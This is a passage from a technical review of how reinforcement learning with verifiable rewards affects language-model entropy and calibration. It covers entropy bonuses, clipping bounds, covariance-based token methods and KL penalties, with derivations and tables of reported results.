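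In its measurements, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 when Qwen3-8B was trained on maths with GRPO. The paper also reports a rise from 0.312 to 0.362 in a version of ECE that counts only the overconfident bins. By definition, this version can't exceed the full ECE, which the paper gives as 0.248, so the two figures must come from different calculations, and the rise in average confidence is more reliable evidence.

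### Four entropy coefficients

Developers usually keep entropy high with an entropy bonus, which adds $\alpha H$ to the objective, where $H$ is the average token entropy and $\alpha$ is a chosen coefficient. Jin and colleagues used this bonus in the most direct test of whether entropy affects calibration. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 maths problems, using coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. The negative coefficient rewards low entropy and so speeds up entropy collapse.

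They then compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong responses. Before training, it was generally higher for right responses. After ordinary GRPO, both kinds had become more probable and the gap between them had narrowed. This effect and the loss of entropy were both largest with a coefficient of −0.001 and shrank as it rose to 0, 0.001 and 0.002. Because the four runs differed only in the coefficient, this looks like good evidence that losing entropy causes overconfidence.

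But the two measurements are nearly the same quantity, because token entropy is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens a model samples. A run with lower entropy therefore assigns its own responses higher log-probabilities on average, whether or not its confidence has moved away from its accuracy.

The narrowing gap is more informative, though it too is partly automatic. Log-probabilities can't go above zero, so values that approach zero also approach each other. Suppose right responses average −0.30 per token and wrong ones −0.40, and training divides every value by ten. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.01, but the responses stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Jin and colleagues did not report AUROC or ECE, or ask the models to state their confidence. They describe the link between entropy collapse and miscalibration as a potential correlation, which is about as much as the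 experiment supports.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* offers a better test of whether the signal survives, comparing right and wrong attempts at the same questions, with 40 to 57 questions for each of 12 models. Wrong attempts had higher token entropy in all 12 models, and the difference was statistically clear in ten. The other two were trained with GTPO, a method that drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of the run. So a model can lose a lot of entropy and still be measurably less certain when it is wrong, but the difference may fade when almost no entropy is left. This fits the voting results in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, where token probabilities became a better guide to right answers after outcome training.

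### What an entropy bonus aims for

Even when a bonus works as intended, it doesn't aim for calibration. Take the questions with two plausible answers again, let $a$ be the chance that the favoured answer is right, and let $p$ be the share of attempts in which the model gives it. With natural logarithms, the reward plus the bonus is highest when

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{2a-1}{\alpha}$$

A calibrated model would have $p = a$. The table gives the value of $p$ that the objective favours instead. The bonus here applies to whole answers, so these coefficients are not comparable with Jin and colleagues' token-level ones.

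| Chance that the favoured answer is right | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88% | 73% | 60% | 55% |
| 75% | 99% | 92% | 73% | 62% |
| 90% | 100% | 98% | 83% | 69% |
| 99% | 100% | 99% | 88% | 73% |

No column matches the first one in every row. A coefficient of 0.5 comes close on hard questions, but 12% of the time on the easiest ones, the model would give the answer it thinks is wrong. The model stays overconfident with small coefficients and becomes underconfident and less accurate with large ones.

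The number of wrong answers also matters. Suppose one answer is right and $N$ others are equally wrong. The best policy gives the right answer a probability of $e^{1/\alpha}/(e^{1/\alpha}+N)$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, that is 99% when $N = 1$, 60% when $N = 100$, and 0.15% when $N = 100{,}000$, a typical order of magnitude for a language model's vocabulary. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) attributes the small gains from entropy bonuses in language models to a huge space of responses with very few good ones. It proposes computing the entropy over a smaller set of tokens, so that the bonus doesn't reward putting probability on nonsense.

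Long reasoning makes the problem worse. According to *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026), the entropy bonus's gradient raises vast numbers of near-zero probabilities and pushes the policy towards a uniform distribution. A coefficient that is harmless in short answers can then divert a growing share of the model's exploration from the reasoning path when responses run to thousands of tokens.

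### Bonuses that overshoot or do nothing

A fixed coefficient is hard to set. In Jin and colleagues' runs, 0.001 eased the collapse, while 0.002 made entropy keep rising late in training. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) found that small coefficients didn't prevent collapse, and that a coefficient of 0.1 made accuracy drop suddenly and response length rise sharply. In *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), the plain bonus often made models write incoherent text.

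The right coefficient also depends on the training data. *Magistral* (2025), a report from the company Mistral, describes two runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with the same coefficient. Entropy fell when the data was all maths and rose far too high when it also included programming.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of post-training, argues that a constant entropy bonus has no stable setting because the pressure towards collapse varies during a run. A coefficient that balances this pressure at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 or too strong at step 400. Jin and colleagues' run with a coefficient of 0.001 suggests that this is a little too pessimistic, but a setting that works in one run clearly can't be relied on to work in the next.

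An adaptive bonus adjusts the coefficient during training instead of keeping it fixed. At each step, if entropy is below a target, the trainer applies the bonus and slightly raises its coefficient. Otherwise, it switches the bonus off and lowers the stored coefficient. Jin and colleagues set the target at the model's entropy before training, about 0.37. Entropy first dropped sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. This solves the problem of tuning the coefficient, but someone still has to choose the target, and there is no particular reason to expect the model's starting entropy to be the right amount of doubt after it has learned more maths.

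### Moving the clipping bounds

Clipping is a way to control entropy without a bonus. It limits how far a token's probability can move while GRPO makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. With the usual range of 0.2, a token in an above-average response gets no further push upward once its probability passes 1.2 times its old value, and a token in a below-average response gets no further push downward once its probability falls below 0.8 times its old value.

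The upper bound mostly affects rare tokens. A token with a 90% chance can't reach 1.2 times its old probability, because that would be 108%, but a token with a 1% chance stops at about 1.2%. If it hits the bound in every batch, it needs about 13 batches to reach 10%. Raising the bound to 1.28 times the old probability, which the training method DAPO made popular, cuts that to about nine. Useful but unusual steps can then become more likely before training shifts most of the probability to common ones.

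Loosening the lower bound has the opposite effect, because it lets training suppress rare tokens further. Jin and colleagues confirmed both effects. Entropy ended at 0.018 with standard GRPO, 0.539 with the upper range at 0.28, 0.016 with the lower range at 0.28, and 0.047 with the lower range tightened to 0.12.

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of clipping by training models on random rewards. These rewards are unrelated to correctness, so on average they shouldn't favour common tokens over rare ones. Entropy still fell under the standard symmetric clipping range, and changing the two bounds moved it in the predicted directions. The effect depends on how unevenly a model spreads probability across tokens. In a 3-billion-parameter language model, the top token had a probability of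 at least 90% at 78% of positions before this training. Clipping had no such effect in a network with untrained weights, where the probabilities are close to uniform.

They also tested clipping with real rewards. After one shared update, they copied the model and the optimizer's full state, then changed only the clipping in the next update. Upper clipping lowered entropy more than twice as much as lower clipping raised it. So part of the entropy collapse comes from clipping, a safeguard in the algorithm, and not from the reward.

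Clipping can't be the only cause of the fall in entropy, though, because it never acts when there is a single update per batch, and entropy in Jin and colleagues' run still fell from about 0.37 to 0.12 in that setting. It fell to 0.023 with two updates per batch and to 0.018 with four. Going from one update to four raised maths accuracy by less than 1 point and lowered pass@64 (success within 64 attempts) from 74.4% to 71.3%. With the raised upper clipping bound, extra updates made entropy rise faster, so repeated updates amplify whatever change in entropy is already under way.

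Narrow training data also lowers entropy. A model trained on 616 similar problems ended with an entropy of 0.024, about a fifth of the 0.118 for a model trained on the full set, but its maths accuracy was no lower (45.1% against 44.1%).

### Restraining selected tokens

More selective methods act on the tokens that change entropy most. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the updates into four cases. Rewarding a common token or penalizing a rare one lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare token or penalizing a common one raises it. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the entropy-lowering updates consistently outweigh the others, and it rescales the two groups to restore balance.

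Since models mostly sample common tokens, most rewarded tokens are common. Jin and colleagues tested this by training on only part of the data. Entropy fell to 0.015, the lowest of all their runs, when they used only tokens from above-average responses, and rose to 0.884, the highest, when they used only tokens from below-average responses. They conclude that tokens from above-average responses, which have positive advantages, are the main cause of the entropy collapse, and they control entropy by raising or lowering those tokens' weight.

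Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov and KL-Cov instead choose tokens with high covariance, those whose probability and advantage are both unusually high or both unusually low. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Clip-Cov randomly picks a few tokens from a high-covariance band and removes them from the update. KL-Cov adds a KL penalty only to the tokens with the highest covariance.

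Hao and colleagues doubt that this covariance picks the right tokens. In their GRPO runs with three models, it had a correlation of at most 0.05 with the actual change in entropy, compared with up to about 0.4 for their own estimate. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a covariance formula did give the correct direction of entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints, but it used changes in the model's token scores that had already happened. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show that the important tokens can be identified beforehand.

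KL-Cov and Clip-Cov both keep entropy high. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library, reports that KL-Cov sustained more than ten times the entropy of plain GRPO. Switching from GRPO to KL-Cov also raised average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks, from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Clip-Cov reached 40.4% and 50.3% on the same models.

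Jin and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in maths and got the same increase in entropy, but average accuracy did not improve. The table gives their results for several methods. The entropy-aware advantage gives extra credit to high-entropy tokens. The last column shows average accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, after training on maths alone.

| Method | Final entropy | Maths accuracy | Maths pass@64 | Programming accuracy |
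|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| Entropy-aware advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% | 11.8% |
| Raised upper bound | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 5.9% |
| Adaptive bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 6.3% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 7.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% |
| Below-average responses only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% | 3.6% |

Higher entropy went with better coverage over 64 attempts, about the same accuracy on a single maths attempt, and much worse accuracy on a single programming attempt. With 64 attempts, the models trained with Clip-Cov and KL-Cov still solved as many programming problems as those trained with GRPO. They could find the answers but gave them less reliably, as one would expect if some of the preserved entropy was noise. Park and colleagues saw a similar pattern in maths across 15 clipping settings, where entropy was strongly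 associated with success over 32 attempts but had no clear relationship with average accuracy.

The entropy-aware advantage was designed to prevent entropy collapse, but Hao and colleagues explain that it makes entropy fall faster once a decline has started. It gives more weight to high-entropy tokens, which produce the largest changes in entropy in either direction.

### Entropy does not rank the methods

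*Not All Entropy Is Equal* made the broadest comparison of these methods. It used six of them, including GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, to train 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on 8,000 problems. The methods' ranking by entropy didn't match their ranking by accuracy, and the best method changed with model size and benchmark. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov had one of the lowest final entropies but the highest average accuracy, 27.8%. At 7 billion, KL-Cov had the highest average, 35.7%. GTPO had almost no entropy left at that size but scored 71.0% on MATH-500, compared with 71.8% for GRPO.

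In one run, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov collapsed from 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. (The results table lists 72.8% for the earlier checkpoint.) Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. By then nearly every rollout in a group was wrong, so the advantages were zero. In most updates, Clip-Cov also had no tokens to act on.

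The study used only one random seed per method, so it can't show that Clip-Cov is generally unstable, and small differences in the rankings may be due to chance. The claim that entropy is a poor guide to accuracy is better supported, because Jin and colleagues' table is also consistent with it. Neither study compared the methods on ECE.

### High entropy with poor calibration

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) did measure ECE in *CARE-RFT*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths, then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using agreement among ten samples as the confidence score. Under GRPO with no KL penalty, token entropy fell to near zero during training and ECE rose from 0.102 to 0.210. Li and colleagues attribute the rise in ECE to the fall in entropy.

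The whole rise in ECE could instead come from lost knowledge. In the paper, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 48.9% to 35.0%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, and majority votes were about as accurate as single attempts, its average confidence was about 59% before training and 56% after. On that estimate, the model became less accurate without becoming more confident.

They also trained one copy on above-average responses only and another on below-average responses only. The second was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.242 against 0.19 for the first, even though training on below-average responses had produced by far the highest entropy in Jin and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues describe the second model as underconfident, with low agreement even on correct answers. Penalising every token in a wrong response had also damaged the model's knowledge, since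 its maths accuracy fell from 41% to 29%.

DAPO didn't help either, although it raises the upper clipping bound. Its ECE was 0.240 at 3 billion parameters and 0.151 at 7 billion, compared with 0.210 and 0.145 for GRPO. DAPO also changes other parts of the algorithm, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping. The result still counts against the idea that a popular defence against entropy collapse also protects calibration.

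### Stated confidence needs low entropy

Ideally, a model has low entropy at the tokens where it states its confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proves that any randomness in the stated number adds its variance to the expected Brier penalty. Suppose an answer is 70% likely to be right. A model that always states 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21. A model that states 50% or 90% with equal chance also averages 70%, but its expected penalty is 0.25. The ideal model states a different number for each level of doubt, but always the same number at a given level. An entropy bonus on those tokens would push it away from that ideal.

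Calibration can also improve while entropy at the confidence tokens stays low. In their study of confidence before and during reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues found that a calibration reward lowered ECE even though this entropy remained low throughout. Damani and colleagues also repaired stated confidence by scoring it. Such scoring rewards lower confidence when an answer is doubtful, whereas an entropy bonus rewards varying the stated number regardless of how doubtful the answer is.

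Entropy control can restore variety in a model's answers. It keeps alternative solutions available, which makes repeated attempts more likely to include a right one. It also keeps some groups of attempts mixed between right and wrong, so that training can continue, and it can stop agreement among attempts from drifting to 100% on questions the model hasn't mastered. But it can't identify which questions the model should be uncertain about, restore knowledge that training has damaged, or ensure that answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time.

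Entropy may still help with stated confidence early in training. Wang and colleagues found that the number of different confidence values a model tried on each question closely tracked the entropy at the confidence tokens. If a model almost never writes "30%", a calibration reward can rarely reinforce that answer. Some extra randomness at the confidence tokens could make the model try lower numbers more often, as long as the randomness disappears once the model has learned when to use them.

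## Does a KL penalty preserve the base model's uncertainty?

A KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from the distribution of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning, whereas an entropy bonus rewards spread of any kind. If the reference model is well calibrated, staying close to it may help the policy stay calibrated too.

In theory, a KL penalty preserves the confidence that the base model states after a given answer and the relative probabilities of different right answers, but not the model's uncertainty about which answer is right. In practice, training often doesn't reach the theoretical solution, and many developers now leave the penalty out.

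### The policy that the penalty aims for

Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the reference model's probability of response $y$. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference model. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another must leave $J$ unchanged, so $r(y) - \beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must be the same for every response. Solving for $\pi$ gives

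$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With a 0/1 reward, the odds of being right are therefore the old odds multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$. For the sculptor question, where the base model is right 30% of the time, this gives:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9999 |

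When β is small, almost none of the base model's doubt about the answer remains. The weight of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* corresponds to multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 72 billion, and the 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* to multiplying them by a number with 435 digits. GRPO weakens the penalty further by dividing rewards by their standard deviation, which at least doubles a 0/1 reward relative to the penalty.

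The KL penalty does preserve the balance between right answers. In the prime number example, the base model gives the right answer 23 on 50% of attempts and the right answer 29 on 30%. The two stay in the ratio 5:3 at the optimum for every β, and their shares approach 62.5% and 37.5% as β approaches zero. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calls this limit the filtered model, which is the base model restricted to its right answers. It is the fully correct policy closest to the base model.

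Dymetman also points out that β is hard to interpret. Reaching a 90% success rate takes a β of 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. In a mixed training set, a single β therefore sets different target success rates for questions with different base success rates.

### A Bayesian reading

The formula for the optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base model as a prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as evidence, and the optimum as the posterior, which training approximates. On this view, training can fail because the target distribution is wrong or because the model approximates the right one badly.

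Korbak and colleagues argue that keeping a full distribution over outputs is useful even when a user wants only the single best summary, because it lets people measure the model's uncertainty. They add that larger models' uncertainty estimates tend to be well calibrated, which makes the models safer to use where mistakes have serious consequences. Methods that sample many answers and take a vote also need a distribution to sample from.

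These are good reasons to want a distribution, but they don't make this posterior an accurate statement of belief. The developer chooses β, so an update of 22,026 to 1 reflects a training setting, not evidence about the sculptor. At small β, the posterior describes what the base model writes when it is right, but no longer shows how often it would be right.

### What the optimum implies for stated confidence

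This argument is deduced from the formula, not found by experiment. A correctness reward does not depend on stated confidence, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* notes. Two responses with the same reasoning and answer but different stated confidences therefore get the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model. At the exact optimum, the model states each confidence level after a given answer as often as the base model did.

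On each question, the odds of being right at every stated confidence level are multiplied by the same $e^{1/\beta}$. The value of $Z$ differs between questions, but it always lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$, so right responses never lose probability and wrong ones never gain it. When the questions are pooled, accuracy among answers with a stated confidence of 90%, for example, can therefore only rise or stay the same.

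Average confidence can rise too, if right answers tended to come with higher confidence, but by no more than accuracy does. Moving 10% of the probability from wrong responses to right ones raises average confidence by at most 10 points, and it rises by the full 10 only if the stated confidence was 0% in all the wrong responses and 100% in all the right ones.

Suppose the base model states 90% confidence in 60% of its attempts at one question, and 70% of those attempts are right. In the rest, it states 50% confidence, and 35% of those are right.

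| | Base | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when stating 90% | 70% | 86% | 95% | 100% |
| Accuracy when stating 50% | 35% | 59% | 80% | 100% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 77% | 79% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 56% | 78% | 90% | 100% |

The base model is overconfident at both levels, and the optimum at β = 0.1 is badly underconfident at both. So the penalty doesn't preserve calibration even in theory, because it preserves the confidence the model expresses while the accuracy of its answers changes.

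The same argument applies to hedging, but abstention is less well preserved because it earns 0, the same reward as a wrong answer. If the base model abstains on 60% of its attempts at a question and is right on 1%, the optimal policy still abstains on 56% at β = 0.5, but on only 0.3% at β = 0.1. On a question the base model never gets right, the optimal policy behaves exactly as the base model does.

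Exact optimisation thus does not add overconfidence on the training questions. A trained model can be more overconfident than its base only if training fell short of the exact optimum, the change appeared on new questions, or the developer left out the penalty.

There is evidence of each. Bereket and Leskovec documented an approximation error, GRPO's biased advantage estimate, although their reward scored predicted probabilities instead of correctness. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA seemed to become more confident on other tasks without becoming more accurate, but it was trained without a KL penalty, so we can't tell whether the new questions or the missing penalty caused the change. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, confidence rose under GRPO and became more uniform, with its variance falling from 0.006 to about 0.001.

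Without the KL penalty, the model can move from "70%" to "99%" by chance or through a change in shared weights, without losing reward. A penalty with any positive coefficient β makes the base model's wording the unique optimum, but the gradient back towards that wording is proportional to β.

### Why a weak penalty can still leave a narrow policy

Preserving the balance between right answers also assumes that the model can represent the optimum and that training finds it. Dymetman's case against the penalty starts from a comparison of two policies with success rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$:

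$$J_1 - J_2 = (\mu_1 - \mu_2) - \beta\,(\text{KL}_1 - \text{KL}_2)$$

In the prime number example, a policy that always answers 23 has a KL divergence of 0.69 from the base model, compared with 0.22 for the 62.5/37.5 mix. With β = 0.001, dropping 29 increases the penalty by about 0.0005 reward points. If keeping both answers makes the model even 0.05 percentage points less accurate, the policy that always answers 23 scores higher. Memorising one right response is easier for a language model than matching the base model's proportions over all of them, which requires getting the probabilities right at every branching point.

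Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the base model produces a correct one about 35% of the time. The trained policy is limited because its third token can depend only on the second, not on the first.

| β | Most common sequences after training |
|---|---|
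| 0.5 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The six other correct sequences, which make up about 49% of the filtered model, almost disappear. Dymetman shows that the same restricted policy can get much closer to the filtered model. But the version that is closest, as measured by forward KL, is right only 39% of the time, so a developer is unlikely to want it.

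The handicap explains only part of the collapse. If each second token must always be followed by the same third token, a policy that is always right can produce at most three sequences, such as 000, 111 and 222. Spreading probability over those three in the base model's proportions is just as accurate as putting it all on 000 and has a lower KL divergence, so the objective is higher with three sequences than with one at every positive β. The policy collapses further, from three sequences to one, because gradient ascent gets stuck or training ends too soon.

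In support of this reading, Dymetman reports that a policy without the handicap, which can represent the filtered model exactly, still collapsed at small β, but collapsed much less when it started from a solution found at a moderate β. Early in training, the reward has a much stronger effect than the penalty, and the policy narrows before the penalty can do much. Sinha and colleagues' view that the penalty merely opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning is therefore a fair description of the path training takes, though not of the exact optimum.

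### Is the target itself collapsed?

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem lies in the target distribution itself. They argue that common settings, such as a low β and equal rewards for all correct answers, tend to specify a target concentrated in one place, so even an algorithm that reached this target exactly would produce little variety.

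Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At β = 0.001, scoring 0.01 more than another response multiplies a response's relative probability by 22,026. If two responses earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model, so lowering β never makes a rare right answer more likely relative to a common one.

For a pure 0/1 reward, only the second reason applies, and it describes preservation more than collapse, because the target is narrow among right answers only if the base model already was. The first reason applies when the reward also includes partial credit, a format score or a length penalty, as many do.

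*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that the policy can't collapse because the optimum gives every response a probability above zero. But that probability may be far too small to matter. At β = 0.1, the wrong answers to the sculptor question have a combined probability of about 0.01%, and at β = 0.001 the model would never produce one in practice.

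GX-Chen and colleagues propose slightly raising the reward for rare right answers. For two right answers to be equally likely at the optimum, the rarer one needs an extra reward of β times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities under the base model. At β = 0.1, that means a reward of 1.05 for answering 29 and 1 for answering 23. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reports that the method improved variety without losing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. The method is meant to increase variety, though, and deliberately discards the base model's relative probabilities.

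### The penalty that the software applies

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so training estimates the KL divergence from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that common ways of doing this don't optimise the intended objective. Of the two estimators compared, K1 is $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ for each sampled token, and K3 adds $\pi_0/\pi - 1$ to K1, a term that averages to zero and reduces noise. Both give the right divergence on average, but the gradient depends on whether the software subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss.

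| Estimator and place | Average effect | Training without delay |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The intended penalty | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None, only noise | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | A distorted penalty | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | A different penalty, token by token | Stable |

Adding K1 to the loss has no effect on average, because its gradient is the gradient of the policy's log-probability, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the policy gradient for the same reason. A developer who adds K1 to the loss could therefore set β to 1 and still have no working penalty.

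GRPO puts the KL estimator K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that this amounts to a forward KL penalty on each token, which averages over the reference model's probabilities instead of the policy's. The $e^{r/\beta}$ policy is therefore not GRPO's optimum. The penalty still pulls a confidence statement that follows an answer back toward the reference model's wording, because forward KL, like reverse KL, is zero only when the two distributions match.

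When β was 0.05, both models that Shah and colleagues trained on maths performed better with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average relative gain was 6% on maths and 19% on college science, which was outside the training data. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 16% on maths and 4% on college science.

The estimates need further correction when the responses come from an older version of the policy. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) work out how to weight each variant in that case. They report that their method, which also updates the reference model during training, scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO on AIME problems. The method changes the clipping as well, so the gain can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

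### Stability against accuracy

The trade-off is clearest in a small planning task. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model to find paths between pairs of nodes in a 100-node network. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but ended up producing only one path for each, and further training lowered its test accuracy. With a penalty, it kept producing many correct paths for each pair but never reached full training accuracy. Larger penalties increased variety and reduced accuracy. They conclude that the penalty helps when the base model is capable and hinders when it is weak.

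In larger models, a very small penalty seems to help little. *AGPO* (2026), which trains mainly on wrong responses, compared three penalty weights (β) on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Raising β from 0 to 0.001 lowered single-attempt accuracy by 0.9 to 1.6 points on five maths benchmarks and didn't improve success within 256 attempts on any of them. Shah and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as β rose from 0.05 to 1.

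A larger penalty doesn't reliably prevent a model from getting worse later in training. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its AIME 2024 score peaked, then continued training with that checkpoint as the reference model. With the penalty coefficient β between 0.001 and 0.1, the score still fell after a short delay. With β = 1, it was stable but stopped improving.

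Their measurements suggest why. Stronger penalties greatly reduced the reverse KL divergence, the kind in the objective, but left the forward KL divergence large. Reverse KL stays small even when the policy almost stops giving a response that the reference model often gives. If a reference model answers 23 and 29 in the ratio 5:3 and the policy's share of 29 falls to 0.1%, the reverse divergence is 0.46. If that share falls to one in a million, the reverse divergence is still only 0.47, while the forward divergence rises from 1.9 to 4.5. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also criticize reverse KL and propose other divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that switching to forward KL doesn't guarantee variety either.

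The penalty has a clearer benefit when the training responses come from a copy of the model that is several updates old, as they often do in large systems. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with delays of 5 to 20 updates, training was unstable without a penalty and stable with β = 0.005, provided the estimator was K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

### Why many recipes drop it

The KL penalty comes from training on human feedback, where a learned model supplies the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that a policy trained only to maximise this reward may exploit the reward model's errors. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that lowering the penalty's weight, β, hurt overall performance badly with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but much less with a 70-billion-parameter one. In RLVR, a program checks the answers, which leaves fewer errors to exploit,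 so the original reason for the penalty is weaker.

*PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang et al., 2026) reports that DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO all remove the KL penalty because it may hold the model too close to its starting point. In the paper's runs with three small models, DAPO averaged 1.5 to 5.2 points more than GRPO with β = 0.001. DAPO also changes the clipping range, so we can't credit those gains to dropping the penalty alone.

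A compromise is to apply the penalty more strongly to some tokens than others, as KL-Cov does. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) relaxes it on tokens where the pretrained model is unsure, and slightly outperformed the standard penalty on an arithmetic task. This approach is sensible for learning new skills but poorly suited to preserving uncertainty, because it constrains the model least where the pretrained model was unsure.

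These arguments for dropping the penalty all concern accuracy, variety or stability. None is based on a test of whether removing it harms calibration.

### Few measurements of calibration

Few studies have directly measured calibration at different values of β, and the clearest used preference training, not RLVR. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs of responses that people had ranked, with β at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. For several kinds of divergence, calibration error grew during training, but it grew less when β was larger. Confidence here meant the model's probability that people would prefer one response to another, so the result may not apply to stated confidence in a maths answer.

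The same paper proves that training can't raise ECE by more than the average of $2\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$ over the prompts. This bound is too loose to be useful. For the sculptor question at β = 1, where the chance of a right answer only goes from 0.30 to 0.54, the KL divergence is 0.12 and the bound allows ECE to rise by 0.99, when ECE can't exceed 1.

Several of the RLVR experiments that measured calibration used no KL penalty, so we can't tell from them whether one would have helped. These include the experiments by Damani and colleagues and by Yaldiz and colleagues, and the *CARE-RFT* run in which ECE doubled. The deduction from the exact optimum suggests that a penalty might help, at least for confidence stated after the answer, and that even a modest β could be enough if training ran long enough for the weak penalty to take effect.

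The benefit also depends on the reference model. Huang and colleagues found that their policy deteriorated quickly when they tied it to the original base model, so they used a later checkpoint. Each time a developer moves the reference to a later checkpoint, the penalty also preserves any overconfidence the model has gained by then. Many starting models are already overconfident, like the three that Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled. A penalty that worked perfectly would keep such models from learning to state lower confidence.

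## Is it enough to reward calibration directly?

A KL penalty can only preserve the confidence that a reference model already has. To improve that confidence, a developer has to score it, and researchers disagree about whether that is enough. Damani and colleagues proved that their RLCR reward, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the correctness reward, is highest when a model gives its best answer and reports its true chance of being right. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model, so training on one combined reward gives up some of each.

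Both claims can be true, because the first is about the best possible policy and the second is about the path training takes towards it. The conflict seems real, but it arises mainly on hard questions where the model states low confidence, rather than where the published derivation locates it.

### The gradient conflict

Let $R$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\phi$ be the confidence that goes with the response. On one question, the policy's accuracy $a$ is the average of $R$ and its average confidence $C$ is the average of $\phi$. The calibration objective penalises the gap between them with a loss $\ell(C,a)$. The derivation takes the inner product of the two gradients, in a form that measures changes to the policy's probabilities instead of its raw weights:

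$$\langle\nabla J_{\text{acc}},\nabla J_{\text{cal}}\rangle=-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial C}\,\text{Cov}(R,\phi)$$

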